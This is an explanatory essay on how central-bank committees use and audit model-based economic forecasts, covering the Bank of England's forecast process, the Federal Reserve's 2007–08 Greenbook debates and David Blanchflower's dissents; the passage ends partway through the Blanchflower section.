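# What happens when policy committees rely on model forecasts they cannot audit

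## How a committee uses a forecast, and what it means to audit one

Governments delegate some decisions about the future to small committees. One committee may set the country's interest rate, while another advises ministers on whether to close schools during an epidemic. The members seldom make their own forecasts. Economists or scientists build a mathematical model, run it, adjust the output and give the committee a projection, which the members discuss before deciding. Most members cannot check the workings because they lack the training, time or code.

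A committee's reliance on forecasts is mostly a division of labour. It becomes a problem when a forecast goes badly wrong and people ask who could have known. Answering them requires finding out what members were shown, what they could have examined, and whether examining it would have changed anything. The Bank of England is a convenient first case because Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has watched its forecasters at work and described what he saw.

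### One round at the Bank of England

The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has nine members: the governor, three deputy governors, the chief economist, and four outsiders appointed by the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister. Their target is 2% inflation. Interest rates take time to affect prices, so members have to think about where inflation is heading. Four times a year, the Bank publishes a forecast for the next three years. Producing each forecast takes about six weeks, according to Bernanke's *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024).

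Work on the forecast begins when the statistics office releases the quarterly national accounts. Staff update the previous forecast with the new data. About five weeks before publication, they hold a "constraints meeting" to settle the numbers for the current quarter and the next one, which the finished forecast has to match. A separate group supplies projections for the rest of the world. Staff then draft the rest of the three-year forecast.

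Members formally receive this staff forecast three to four weeks before they vote. They question it, staff do more analysis, and further meetings follow. About a week before the policy meeting, staff present a near-final draft, and members sign it off. Members discuss the interest rate on a Friday and the following Tuesday, vote on Wednesday, and publish everything on Thursday.

People change the numbers at every stage. Economists call it a judgement when someone alters a model's output for reasons that the model does not contain. Staff make the first judgements and members add theirs. In the years before Bernanke's visit, for example, members had come to believe that high inflation was feeding into pay more strongly, and for longer, than the models showed, so they altered the projected paths of pay and inflation. Judgements accumulate because staff normally add each round's to those of earlier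 rounds. Staff keep records of them, but Alan Taylor, an MPC member since 2024, warned in *Central reservations* (2026) that the remains of old assumptions can come to dominate, unnoticed, a forecast that staff always build on the last one.

The Bank of England's central forecast is a single path for inflation, growth and unemployment that the Bank presents as the most likely outcome, given certain assumptions. The committee has no formula for turning this forecast into an interest rate. In July 2026 all nine members had the same central forecast, but six voted to keep the rate at 3.75% and three voted to raise it, according to that month's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026).

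At the time of Bernanke's review, the forecast was officially the committee's "best collective judgement", a phrase he noted nobody had defined. It is now a staff proposal that a majority of members accept as a reasonable baseline. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) explained the change as a way to rely less on any single model or projection. Since November 2025 each member has also had space in the published minutes to explain their own view.

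### What goes into the number

According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the first two quarters of the forecast rely on statistical models, which extrapolate patterns in recent data without explaining why people behave as they do. Later quarters rely on a structural model, a set of equations that describe how households, firms and policy affect one another. One equation might relate spending to incomes and interest rates, and another might relate wages to unemployment. A computer solves the equations together, quarter by quarter, so that a higher interest rate reduces spending, which raises unemployment and slows the growth of wages and then prices.

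The Bank's main structural model, COMPASS, is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. Bernanke thought the Bank should replace or at least thoroughly rebuild it. In a DSGE model, households and firms decide what to spend or invest today based on what they expect later (dynamic). Random shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, keep hitting them (stochastic). Everyone's choices have to fit together at the same time (general equilibrium).

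Any model also needs conditioning assumptions, which are paths that the forecasters take as given. The Bank takes future interest rates and energy prices from financial markets, and taxes and public spending from the government's announced plans. The forecast estimates what would happen if these assumptions held. Committee members need not believe the assumptions, which can become outdated within days.

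That happened in November 2026, during a war in the Middle East. For the November issue of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), staff used energy prices averaged over the 15 working days to 27 October, when Brent crude stood at about $108 a barrel, and projected inflation of 4.9% for the second quarter of 2027. Less than three weeks after publication, oil had fallen by about 10% and gas by 4%. Ingham reported in *Inflation peak could be lower if energy prices hold, says Bailey* (2026) that the governor, Andrew Bailey, told MPs the peak would "mechanically" be lower if prices stayed there, a revision that would require no change to the model's equations.

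### Four ways to check a forecast

Auditing a forecast means checking it by inspecting its workings, reproducing it, scoring its past record, or testing it under other assumptions. People often treat these as the same check, but a forecast can pass one and fail another.

Inspection means reading the equations, the data and the list of judgements, and asking whether each is reasonable. For instance, a reader of the version of COMPASS that Bernanke examined would have found that long-run inflation expectations were fixed at 2%, and could have asked whether that was still sensible. The great advantage of inspection is that it can reveal a flaw before the forecast fails. Its weakness is that a reader may find each part reasonable and still not see what the parts do in combination.

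Reproducing a forecast means running the same data through the same code and checking whether the same numbers come out. This catches slips, such as a wrong file or an unrecorded adjustment, but doesn't show whether the model is any good. A forecast that relies heavily on judgement is also harder to reproduce, because the person repeating it needs the judgements as well as the code, and Bernanke found staff doing by hand steps that a computer should have done. In January 2026 the Bank released code and data for evaluating its past forecasts. Outsiders can use them to rerun the scoring, but they would need a good deal more to rerun the forecasts themselves.

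Anyone with the old forecasts and the outcomes can score a model's forecasts without seeing its code or equations. The usual measure is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared forecast error. It gives the size of a typical error, with large errors counting extra. Bank of England staff put it at 0.6 percentage points for one-year-ahead inflation forecasts in 2015–19, and at 3.7 percentage points for 2022–25.

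The second figure alone doesn't show that the Bank forecast badly, because a turbulent economy makes everybody's forecasts worse. Staff therefore also ran rival methods on the data available at the time. Over 2015–25, a simple model that extrapolates inflation from its own past would have made one-year-ahead errors about 20% larger than the Bank's. For unemployment in the current quarter, the same sort of model would have made errors only about 30% as large as the Bank's. Part of the reason is that the Bank's forecasts assumed an end date for the Covid furlough scheme, and the government kept changing it.

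Scores are hard to dispute, but they come late, since a three-year-ahead forecast can't be scored for three years. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, makes a different objection in his foreword to the evaluation. He argues that the forecast's main purpose is not accuracy but helping members form a view, debate it and set good policy. He has a point, though a committee can also have a thorough discussion based on an inaccurate forecast.

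The remaining check is to change an assumption and run the model again. In April 2026, with energy prices jumping, the Bank published three such scenarios and no central forecast. Both the energy shock and the "second-round effects", in which higher energy prices push up wages and prices generally, grew worse from the mildest scenario to the most severe, so a reader could not separate their effects on inflation. Taylor later showed all nine combinations of the two, including the six the Bank had not published. The strength of second-round effects made little difference to inflation in the first year, when the energy shock accounted for most of the variation, but it mattered more in the second and third years. On these paths, a member who planned to hold off until second-round effects showed up in the inflation figures would have waited about a year.

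Such tests can bear directly on the vote. In the July 2026 round, staff also simulated what simple policy rules would prescribe. Under the adverse scenario, the rules prescribed tighter policy than markets expected; under the central forecast and the milder scenario, they prescribed looser policy after the first year. But staff can only vary an assumption that somebody has thought to question.

### When a check is impossible

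Sometimes the auditor cannot examine the model because the code is unpublished, a company owns it, or the committee meets the next day and nobody is free to rerun it. The remedy is to give the auditor access, which depends on rules, contracts, enough staff, and enough time before the meeting.

At other times the auditor has every file and still cannot tell why the model produces a particular number, so more disclosure does not help. A large machine-learning model is the clearest case, because it may contain millions of fitted numbers, none of which stands for anything an economist would recognise. Dhami and colleagues describe AI tools as increasingly part of the Bank's analytical work, so this problem is relevant to the MPC. Conventional forecasts can become opaque too, and Taylor gives an example from his own committee.

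The Bank's forecasts take future interest rates from the market. Taylor argues that this path included a risk premium, which made it higher than the rates people actually expected. Those higher rates would normally have pushed inflation down in the second and third years, yet the published forecasts had it at or close to 2%. Read back through COMPASS, the forecasts implied that positive demand shocks would hold inflation up throughout the forecast period, though no one had necessarily decided to predict them. The shocks did not occur, and from February 2025 to February 2026 inflation tended to be lower and the economy weaker than projected.

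Taylor thought the policy built into those forecasts was too tight, and his account suits that view. But he sat on the committee that approved them and could question Bank staff, and he still describes the implied shocks as partly hidden.

The checks a committee can still use depend on whether it lacks access to the model, understanding of it, or both. Reproduction requires access but hardly any understanding, while inspection requires both. Scoring requires neither, provided that someone kept the old forecasts and that the past is still a guide. Scenario tests require someone who can run the model and enough understanding to choose assumptions that matter.

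### Deferring, overriding, dissenting

One danger for members who cannot check a forecast is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. Following bad advice is an error of commission. Members might accept a model's forecast of falling inflation, for example, even though the business surveys they have been given show firms planning large price rises. Missing what the aid leaves out is an error of omission. A model that doesn't include banks cannot produce a warning about them, and members may not think to ask.

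The term is an imperfect fit for a committee. Economists adjust a forecast by hand at several stages before it reaches the MPC, so a member who defers to it is deferring partly to colleagues.

An override is a decision or number that departs from what the model or automated aid recommended. MPC members overrode a number when they altered the projected path of pay. A committee can also leave the forecast unchanged and override the decision, by setting an interest rate that the forecast doesn't support. Either kind of override may correct an error or introduce one.

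Dissent is a recorded vote or statement by a member against the majority's decision or forecast. In November 2026 eight members of the MPC voted to raise the rate to 4%, and Catherine Mann voted for 4.25%. Her dissent over the rate is on the record, but dissent over the forecast is much harder to trace. Bernanke found that the Bank had no formal mechanism for it, although members could air their differences in speeches or before Parliament. The lack of a recorded objection to a forecast in the minutes from those years therefore doesn't show that all nine members believed it.

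### How much weight should the forecast get?

Suppose a committee has a model's forecast of inflation and also a view of its own, and takes a weighted average of the two. Let m be the typical error of the model and c the typical error of the committee. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the two go wrong independently and 1 if they always go wrong together. The model gets weight w and the committee's view gets the rest, 1 − w. If neither leans systematically high or low, the square of the average's typical error is

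w²m² + (1 − w)²c² + 2w(1 − w)·r·m·c

and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (c² − r·m·c) / (m² + c² − 2r·m·c)

Committees combine forecasts through discussion rather than calculation, so w is best read as describing how heavily they rely on the model. For example, a model might have a typical error of 1.0 percentage point and a committee a typical error of 1.5 points.

| Situation | m | c | r | Weight on the model | Typical error of the average |
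|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members form their views independently | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Members form their views from the same model | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| The model gets worse and nobody notices | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.46 |
| The model gets worse and the committee adjusts | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.20 |

Combining the model's forecast with the independent view of a committee that forecasts distinctly worse still cuts the typical error from 1.0 to 0.83, because some of the mistakes cancel. Once members have taken their views from the model, nearly all of that gain disappears. If r rises to 0.67, the best weight on the model reaches 1 and the committee's own view adds nothing. r could plausibly get that high at the Bank, where members receive the staff forecast three to four weeks before they vote and spend most of their meeting time on it.

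The lower half of the table shows what happens when the model deteriorates. Its typical error doubles, but the committee gives it the same weight as before. The weighted average is now off by 1.46, barely better than the 1.5 members would have had without the model. If members had known the model had deteriorated, they could have cut its weight to 0.36 and reduced the error to 1.20.

The right weight depends only on r and the ratio of m to c. The Bank's one-year-ahead inflation errors grew about sixfold between 2015–19 and 2022–25, but if the members' unaided guesses had also become six times worse, the right weight would not have changed. The committee therefore needs to know whether the model has got worse relative to the members' own judgement. Scoring can establish that, but only once outcomes are known, which takes a year for a one-year-ahead forecast.

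## The Federal Reserve in 2007 and 2008

In the United States, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the target for the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. When every seat is filled, it has twelve voters: seven governors in Washington, the president of the New York Fed, and four of the other eleven regional Fed presidents, who take turns voting. The presidents without a vote still attend and join the discussion. The Fed publishes full transcripts about five years later, so we can now read how the committee handled its forecast as the worst recession since the 1930s began.

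### The Greenbook and the model behind it

Before each meeting, economists at the Fed's Board in Washington sent committee members a staff forecast, called the Greenbook after the colour of its cover. The economist Christopher Sims had talked to forecasters at four central banks, including the Fed, for *The Role of Models and Probabilities in the Monetary Policy Process* (2002), and found that they relied mainly on judgement. Specialists each projected their own part of the economy, such as housing, consumer spending or trade, and staff then reconciled the projections. Staff used models in a supporting role, to check the specialists' projections and to work out what would happen under other assumptions.

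The main supporting model was FRB/US, which the Board had used since 1996. It is a structural model with a few hundred equations and is less tightly derived from theory than a DSGE model. In FRB/US, the central bank influences spending through interest rates, share prices, house prices and the exchange rate. If house prices fall in the model, households cut their spending by a few cents for each dollar of wealth they have lost. Unemployment rises, the Fed lowers its rate, and spending recovers.

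A fall in house prices also damages lenders, because borrowers default and banks lose capital. A bank short of capital turns away even customers who could repay, and with fewer people able to get a mortgage, house prices fall further. FRB/US had no bank balance sheets, so its equations could not produce this loop.

### December 2007: a forecast without a recession

Economists later dated the start of the recession to December 2007. Seventeen Fed governors and Reserve Bank presidents, ten of them with votes, met on the 11th of that month. The Federal Reserve's transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 11, 2007* (2007), records that William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's market operations, briefed them before they heard the forecast.

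Dudley showed the committee members a study by the bank UBS of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities assembled from slices of other debts, here mostly mortgages. If mortgage losses were 50 percent higher than UBS assumed, average losses on the riskier kind of CDO would triple. The slices of those CDOs that investors had considered safest would lose about half their value instead of almost nothing. A modest error in forecasting mortgage losses could therefore cause a much larger error in forecasting banks' losses. Dudley nevertheless told members that fear was diminishing and that the broad dimensions of the crisis might now be clear.

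David Stockton, the Board's head of research, then presented the Greenbook. The staff expected no growth in the current quarter, followed by growth of 1¼% in 2008 and 2.1% in 2009. "Despite all the financial turmoil, the economy avoids recession," he said, and he joked that the Board had just approved more frequent drug tests for senior staff.

Charles Evans, president of the Chicago Fed, asked how the forecast took account of mortgage losses and bank write-downs. Stockton answered that the standard models had "very rudimentary financial transmission mechanisms", consisting mostly of a few interest rates and asset prices. In past periods of financial stress, people and firms had tended to spend less than the models' equations predicted, so staff had lowered this forecast by hand. Since October they had increased the adjustment by enough to lower forecast GDP by about a quarter of one per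 cent, with over half of the effect in housing. Stockton said that beyond housing they were "very loosely calibrating it", and he called it a lot of guesswork.

The Greenbook's estimate of the equilibrium interest rate, the rate that would bring the economy back to its potential, had fallen by about three-quarters of a point. Evans asked how much independent information that contained, a question he could ask without access to the model's code. Stockton said it contained none, because staff had simply translated the weaker growth forecast into an interest rate. The lower estimate was therefore not a second piece of evidence. Later in the meeting Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, used a similar FRB/US estimate to argue for a rate cut. *December 2007, part 3; It’s lonely at the top*, a post on the economics blog The Money Illusion, quotes him as adding that the estimate was "just a summary of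 the revision of the forecast".

### Who doubted it, and in which direction

Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, thought the forecast was too optimistic, and he based his argument largely on the Greenbook's own numbers. Staff had rarely forecast two successive quarters of growth below 1%, and when they had, a recession had often been close or already under way. In the past, when unemployment had risen by half a percentage point, it had gone on to rise much further, but the Greenbook projected that it would rise by little more than half a point and then stop. Rosengren also objected to the model. Severe disruptions to lending are so rare that postwar data contain hardly any from which to estimate their effects, and he suspected that the current disruption would do more damage than the model implied.

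Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, relied on what she heard from lenders and saw in markets. The failures so far had been in what she called the shadow banking sector, where firms financed mortgages and other assets by issuing short-term debt. If banks replaced only part of that lending, she said, the credit crunch could push the economy into recession. Frederic Mishkin, a governor, put the chance of a recession at nearly 50%. The Greenbook included one alternative scenario with a bigger fall in house prices and another with a credit crunch, and Mishkin thought either shock would probably cause the other. Stockton had already conceded that the two might not be independent.

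Other members thought the forecast too gloomy. Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed noted that most private forecasters expected a quicker recovery. Thomas Hoenig of the Kansas City Fed found that his own forecast was higher than the Greenbook's largely because the staff had made judgemental adjustments for housing and financial stress spilling over into consumer spending. He thought the Greenbook might be better read as a pessimistic case than as the most likely one.

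Hoenig had inspected the forecast competently and found the adjustment that mattered most. He wanted to give it less weight, although it was the only part of the forecast that allowed for the banks missing from the model. Rosengren looked at the same omission and concluded that the allowance was too small.

The committee voted nine to one to cut its rate by a quarter of a point, to 4¼%, with Rosengren dissenting because he wanted a larger cut, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2007). The minutes also mention the risk that tight credit would slow the economy and that the slowdown would tighten credit further, but most members thought a quarter point was enough for the time being.

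### January 2008: Lacker's question

Bernanke called an unscheduled conference on 9 January because he thought the committee's rate was too high for the risks. In the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on January 9, 2008* (2008), Stockton presents a provisional update, which he says staff produced without running their full forecasting machinery. It had unemployment at 5.2% at the end of 2008 and 5.3% at the end of 2009. (It reached 10% in October 2009.)

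Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, then asked about nonlinearity. In a linear model, doubling a shock doubles its effect. Some economists instead describe the economy as switching between growth and recession, with different behaviour in each. Unemployment had just risen by 0.3 percentage points in a month, and according to a well-known rule of thumb, a rise of more than that tends to be followed by a far larger one. Lacker wanted to know whether the staff forecast already reflected the chance of such a switch, or whether members should adjust for it themselves.

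Whether a forecast is an average or the most likely outcome affects how a committee votes. If the economy will either grow by 3% or shrink by 1%, with equal odds, the average is 1% growth, which will not happen. A committee that takes 1% as the likely outcome will choose a rate suited to a mild slowdown, which is too high if the recession comes and too low if it doesn't. In December Stockton himself had said that his "muddle-through" forecast might look like the average of two worse outcomes, though he still found it more plausible than either.

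Stockton answered candidly but did not give Lacker a number. "I believe in nonlinear dynamics," he said, to laughter. He explained that the forecast was the staff's best judgement, not the output of a linear model, and that it would take little more bad news to move them into "recession mode". But they would not call a recession until they saw weak spending data, which would arrive a month or two late.

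Bernanke said that, as far as he knew, U.S. growth had never stayed below 2% for a sustained period without a recession following. The staff's central forecast was for growth of about 1% in 2008 without a recession, which by his account would be unprecedented. He put the odds of a recession that year at 50% or more.

He then described the condition of the banks, using figures he had requested from the Board's supervisors. Since August, 21 large banking organisations had announced $75 billion of exceptional markdowns and had raised or planned to raise $50 billion of capital. They had also taken roughly $250 billion of assets back onto their balance sheets, and the supervisors had identified another $250–300 billion that might follow. A banker had told him that lenders would look after their regular customers provided there was no recession, and that "there is no Plan B".

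The Fed therefore had considerable information about what its model left out, but it was in a different department. After Bernanke read out the figures, Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed, asked him to send them to members to help with their analysis.

Rosengren and Evans would have cut by half a point that afternoon, and Yellen by a quarter. Most speakers preferred to wait for the scheduled meeting, several because a sudden move might look like panic. Within two weeks the committee cut by three-quarters of a point between meetings, and it cut by another half point on 30 January. By the end of April the rate was 2%. The staff's December forecast had assumed no cut in January, and the committee did not wait for the forecast to change before overriding that assumption.

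### August and September 2008: the adjustment grows

By summer the staff's adjustments had become large. According to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 5, 2008* (2008), David Wilcox, standing in for Stockton, said that for several rounds the staff had kept projected growth "substantially weaker" than their forecasting models indicated. His reasons were that the country might be entering a recession, when spending tends to fall short of what the fundamentals imply, and that financial markets were restraining the economy in ways the models were "ill-equipped to capture".

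Unemployment and financial conditions were worse than staff had expected, but growth in the second quarter seemed to have been stronger. Staff gave more weight to the labour market data. They treated the strong growth as an error of timing and moved some of the expected weakness into the second half of the year. They also assumed greater financial restraint and extended the recovery period into 2010. Lower oil prices and some extra government support offset part of the effect, leaving projected growth 0.1 percentage points lower for the rest of 2008 and 0.2 percentage points lower for 2009.

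Anyone who reran the models without these judgements would have got a healthier economy and a worse forecast.

Plosser asked whether the crisis had damaged the financial system's capacity to match savers with borrowers, which would lower what the economy could produce as well as what people wanted to buy. David Reifschneider, a Board economist, said that staff had debated this after a visitor from the Bank of England raised it. They had looked for such an effect in the early 1990s, when American banks were last short of capital. "It could be there, and we just couldn't find it," he said.

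Requiring a model could also lead members to dismiss a warning. When Bernanke argued that the collapse of a major market could do sudden and disproportionate damage to the economy, Lacker replied that he would be interested in seeing a model. The request was reasonable, but the Fed's main model did not include banks, so a member who accepted only modelled risks would have had to disregard this one.

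Dennis Lockhart, president of the Atlanta Fed, listed the assumptions his forecast shared with the Greenbook: housing would stabilise in the second half of 2009, inflation would fade, oil prices would stay down, and financial stress would diminish the following year. These felt like "bets" to him, but he still judged the risks to growth and inflation to be roughly in balance. The committee held its rate at 2%, but Fisher voted to raise it because he was worried about inflation.

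The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The FOMC met the next day, and Stockton told members that the staff's basic outlook had not changed much. Rosengren argued for a cut, but he had no vote that year. The committee voted unanimously to keep its interest rate at 2%. It made an emergency cut of half a point on 8 October, and by mid-December its target was close to zero.

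### How large the errors were

Potter (2011), in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, evaluated forecasts by the New York Fed's own economists. In October 2007, they expected the economy to grow by 2.6% in 2008. By the estimate available in 2011, it had shrunk by 3.3%, so their forecast was 5.9 percentage points too high. Based on the errors of the previous two decades, forecasters could have expected to be within 1.3 points about 70% of the time.

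The unemployment forecast was even further outside the normal range of error. In April 2008, the New York economists' forecast for the end of 2009 was too low by 4.4 percentage points, or more than six million people. A normal error would have been up to 0.7 points. Unemployment is the fairer test because statisticians hardly revise it. Their first estimates of growth in 2008 were only mildly negative, so the growth forecast would have looked more accurate at the time.

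The New York forecast was separate from the Greenbook, and the transcript gives several others to set beside it.

| Forecast for growth in 2008 | Made in | Forecast | Error against −3.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed staff | October 2007 | 2.6% | 5.9 points |
| Board staff (Greenbook) | October 2007 | just under 1¾% | about 5 points |
| Chicago Fed | December 2007 | 2¼% | about 5.6 points |
| Board staff (Greenbook) | December 2007 | 1¼% | about 4.6 points |

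All of the forecasts were badly wrong, but the Greenbook's was the least wrong, so replacing it with the Chicago or New York forecast would have made the error larger. Christina and David Romer have tested over a longer period whether the committee's forecasts improve on its staff's.

Forecasters can miss the most likely path and still warn of the risks around it, so Potter also checked the New York economists' risk estimates. They saw mostly downside risks throughout, but until the autumn of 2008 they put the probability of a recession as deep as the actual one at no more than 15%. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the bank, noticed that share prices had fallen about as far as in countries that had suffered depressions. Taking that into account raised the probability to about 50%. Barro could make this comparison without knowing how the New York forecast worked.

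Potter, who worked at the New York Fed, gives three causes. Its economists had studied the rise in house prices without finding convincing evidence that houses were overvalued, so they played down the risk of a large fall. He thinks they should have needed much less evidence before becoming concerned. They had also done too little work on the new kinds of mortgage finance, partly because they assumed that markets were efficient. Finally, they underestimated the feedback between the financial system and the rest of the economy. They understood the risk of a financial crisis from mid-2007, but did not fully connect it to jobs and output until 2008.

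He considers complacency the biggest failure. Recessions had been mild and rare since the mid-1980s, a period economists call the Great Moderation, and stability had come to seem easy to maintain. Forecasters had also calculated their error bands from those quiet years, so the bands reflected the same complacency.

### Blinkers, or bad luck shared by everyone?

In *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), the sociologists Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz use the FOMC's transcripts to argue that members made sense of events mainly through macroeconomic theory, which made it hard to connect foreclosures to the securities built on mortgages, and those securities to the wider economy. Members also tended to interpret uncomfortable facts favorably.

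There were many examples of the second habit at the December 2007 meeting. Plosser called the banks' write-downs a healthy part of the process, and Fisher saw benefits in markets finding realistic prices. But some members made the connection. Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, warned that day of a "self-reinforcing adverse spiral" in which lenders cut credit further than the fundamentals justified. By then, estimating the size of the link was harder than seeing it. Staff
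 put the effect at a quarter of one per cent of GDP, the unit in which the committee debated.

One objection to Fligstein and his co-authors is that nearly everybody else missed the crisis too. Potter compared his colleagues' forecasts with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of forecasts from more than 50 business economists, and found that the two moved closely together. This counts against any explanation based on the Fed's own culture. It counts less against one based on the discipline of macroeconomics, because the private forecasters had mostly learned the same subject and used similar methods.

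Potter concedes that Nouriel Roubini, an economist who distrusted the Great Moderation, gauged the potential for a disaster far better than the New York Fed's staff. But among hundreds of forecasters, a few are always predicting disaster, and in 2007 the committee had no obvious way to tell which to believe.

The agreement also weakened one of the committee's checks. The New York Fed's *FRBNY Blackbook* (2007), a briefing book for the December meeting, compared its forecast with those of the Greenbook and private forecasters. Such a comparison can catch a mistake made by one team alone, but it mostly provides reassurance when the teams' errors are highly correlated. In December, Plosser used the private forecasts as a reason to be more optimistic than the staff.

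### Would reading the equations have helped?

The committee had about as much disclosure as it could have wanted about the absence of banks from the FRB/US model. Members did not need to read the equations to learn of it, because Stockton told them in December 2007, adding that he had said it before, and Wilcox told them again in August 2008. The Board had also published a guide to the model in 1996.

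Committee members cannot learn the size of an effect by reading an equation that leaves it out. Staff had to estimate the size from history, and in December 2007 they based the Greenbook's credit crunch scenario on a mild episode, the early 1990s. Under that scenario, a standard policy rule had the Fed's rate bottoming out at 2.6%. The actual low, a year later, was close to zero, so the scenario was far too mild. A member would have learned more by asking which episode it came from, and what would happen if this one were three times worse, than by reading all the code.

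In June 2005 Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, directly challenged an important assumption in the New York economists' work on house prices, according to Potter's reply to readers under his article. The committee had the access and expertise to inspect such assumptions, but it had no agreed way to act on a doubt that nobody could yet prove.

### What changed afterwards

The first big change was in how the Fed examined banks. In early 2009, supervisors tested whether large banks would have enough capital to keep lending through a recession longer and deeper than most forecasters expected. Potter presents this as a way to make policy robust to a bad forecast, because supervisors did not have to believe the deeper recession would happen, and it became less likely if banks held enough capital to survive it. Congress made such stress tests a regular requirement in 2010.

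The stress tests bring banks back into the analysis but leave out their effect on the economy. Supervisors assume a recession and calculate each bank's losses. They don't then calculate how much worse the recession would get if the banks responded by cutting their lending.

Economists also gave credit a larger place in their models. Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide ran a DSGE model with a simple credit market, of a kind that existed before the crisis, on data from 2008. In *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (2015), they report that the model predicts a sharp contraction once it includes the jump in borrowing costs in the last quarter of 2008. That is much better than the Fed's forecasters did, but the jump came after Lehman failed, so the model would have had no such signal in December 2007.

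In 2014 the Board published the FRB/US code and data, so outsiders can now run the model. They still wait about five years to see the forecasts that staff adjust by hand and present to the committee.

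## Two members who voted against the forecast: Blanchflower in 2008 and Svensson in 2010–13

Nearly unanimous FOMC votes in 2007 and 2008 hid most of the doubt about the forecast. In Britain and Sweden, each member votes for the rate he or she thinks right, and the central bank publishes the votes by name within weeks. David Blanchflower at the Bank of England and Lars Svensson at Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, repeatedly voted for lower rates than their colleagues wanted. Blanchflower rejected the forecast because other evidence contradicted it, while Svensson worked through the forecast and disputed particular numbers in it.

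### Blanchflower's evidence

Blanchflower, a labour economist at Dartmouth College, sat on the MPC from 2006 to 2009 and split his time about equally between the United States and Britain. In 2007 he gave a speech called "The economics of walking about", by which he meant looking at what people and firms are doing before consulting a theory. He began voting for cuts that October. In February 2008 the other eight members cut the rate by a quarter of a point to 5.25%, but he wanted a cut of half a point, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2008).

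Blanchflower set out his case that April in a speech, *Inflation, Expectations and Monetary Policy* (2008). He had followed twelve monthly series for the United States and divided the American downturn into four phases. The housing market slowed first. In the second phase, house prices fell, consumer confidence dropped, and fewer Americans told pollsters that jobs were plentiful. Growth in pay, consumption and employment slowed in the third, and the fourth, recession, had begun by about January 2008. He placed Britain in the third phase, about six months behind the United States.

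British official statistics did not yet show much of this. In the last quarter of 2007 employment rose by 175,000 and unemployment fell by 61,000. Blanchflower relied on figures that he expected to turn earlier. Total hours worked had fallen, more part-time workers could not find full-time jobs, and recruiters reported slower growth in demand for staff. His method was weak in that he extrapolated from a single country and identified the phases by eye, but he published the sequence before Britain had gone through all of it.

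He also watched surveys of firms, which he tabulated in an October lecture, *Where next for the UK economy?* (2008). Such surveys report a balance, which is the percentage of firms answering "up" minus the percentage answering "down". In the survey of manufacturers by the CBI, an employers' group, the balance for optimism fell from −18 in January to −40 in July. In the British Chambers of Commerce survey, the balance for service firms' domestic orders fell from +18 at the end of 2007 to −8 in the second quarter of 2008.

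None of this would have justified a rate cut if inflation had been about to run out of control. Oil and food prices were pushing it well above target, and second-round effects on pay might keep it there. Blanchflower had spent his career studying how firms set wages, and he put the risk of a wage-price spiral at "essentially nil". Unions represented only 16% of private-sector workers, and people who fear for their jobs don't press for large pay rises.

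Blanchflower also examined the wage data more closely than most members could have. The two main earnings indices came from a survey that left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, which employed about two-fifths of private-sector workers. Pay in small firms responds fastest to a downturn, so he expected the indices to overstate wage growth during one. He preferred the Labour Force Survey, which covers employees in firms of every size and showed growth in hourly pay slowing from 4.7% at the end of 2005 to 2.6% at the end of 2007.

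### The August 2008 forecast

The committee cut its rate to 5% in April and then held it there. Blanchflower voted for another quarter-point cut at each of the next four meetings, according to Central Banking's *Bank split three ways for second straight month*. The last of these, in August, coincided with a new forecast. Seven members voted to hold, Blanchflower voted for 4.75%, and Tim Besley, an economist from the London School of Economics, voted for 5.25%.

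The Bank of England's August 2008 *Inflation Report* projected that output would be "broadly flat over the next year or so" and then gradually recover. It projected that inflation would rise further before falling to a little below 2%. The committee saw the risks to growth as mainly on the downside and the risks to inflation as mainly on the upside. The report disclosed that members held a range of views on the central forecast, but not which member held which view. Blanchflower had no formal way to dissent from the forecast itself, but he gave his own expectations in his October lecture.

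| | MPC's central forecast, August 2008 | Blanchflower, October 2008 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Flat for about a year, then a slow recovery | Falling through 2009 | Fell 6.3% from peak to trough |
| Jobs | Employment "falls a little" | Over two million unemployed by Christmas | Unemployment passed two million around the turn of the year |
| Inflation | Well above target, then a little below 2% | Below 1%, perhaps negative | 5.2% in September 2008, 1.1% a year later |

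Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found that GDP took more than five years to return to its earlier level. The MPC had published a chart of the growth rates it considered possible. The chart's axis stopped at −2%, and its range was meant to contain the outcome nine times out of ten.

The comparison slightly favours Blanchflower, because by late October he knew about the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the committee in August did not. His April speech is the fairer test. In it he warned of recession, expected inflation to undershoot the target, and called a fall of about a third in house prices plausible, though not certain; they fell by about a fifth. The downturn, however, had started before Lehman collapsed. GDP shrank by 0.5% in the third quarter, and Blanchflower argued that most of that fall came before the worst of the financial turmoil. In November the Bank of England's *Inflation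 Report* said that a recession had probably begun.

### Why the other members held the rate

Blanchflower's colleagues had seen the same surveys. The Bank of England's *Minutes of Monetary Policy Committee Meeting 6 and 7 August 2008* (2008) cover the CBI's figures, consumer confidence, falling vacancies and a drop of nearly 10% in house prices. But official statistics were less alarming. The first estimate showed GDP growing by 0.2% in the second quarter, but statisticians later revised this to a fall. Retail sales had risen by 3.6% in May and fallen by 3.9% in June, so they were hard to interpret.

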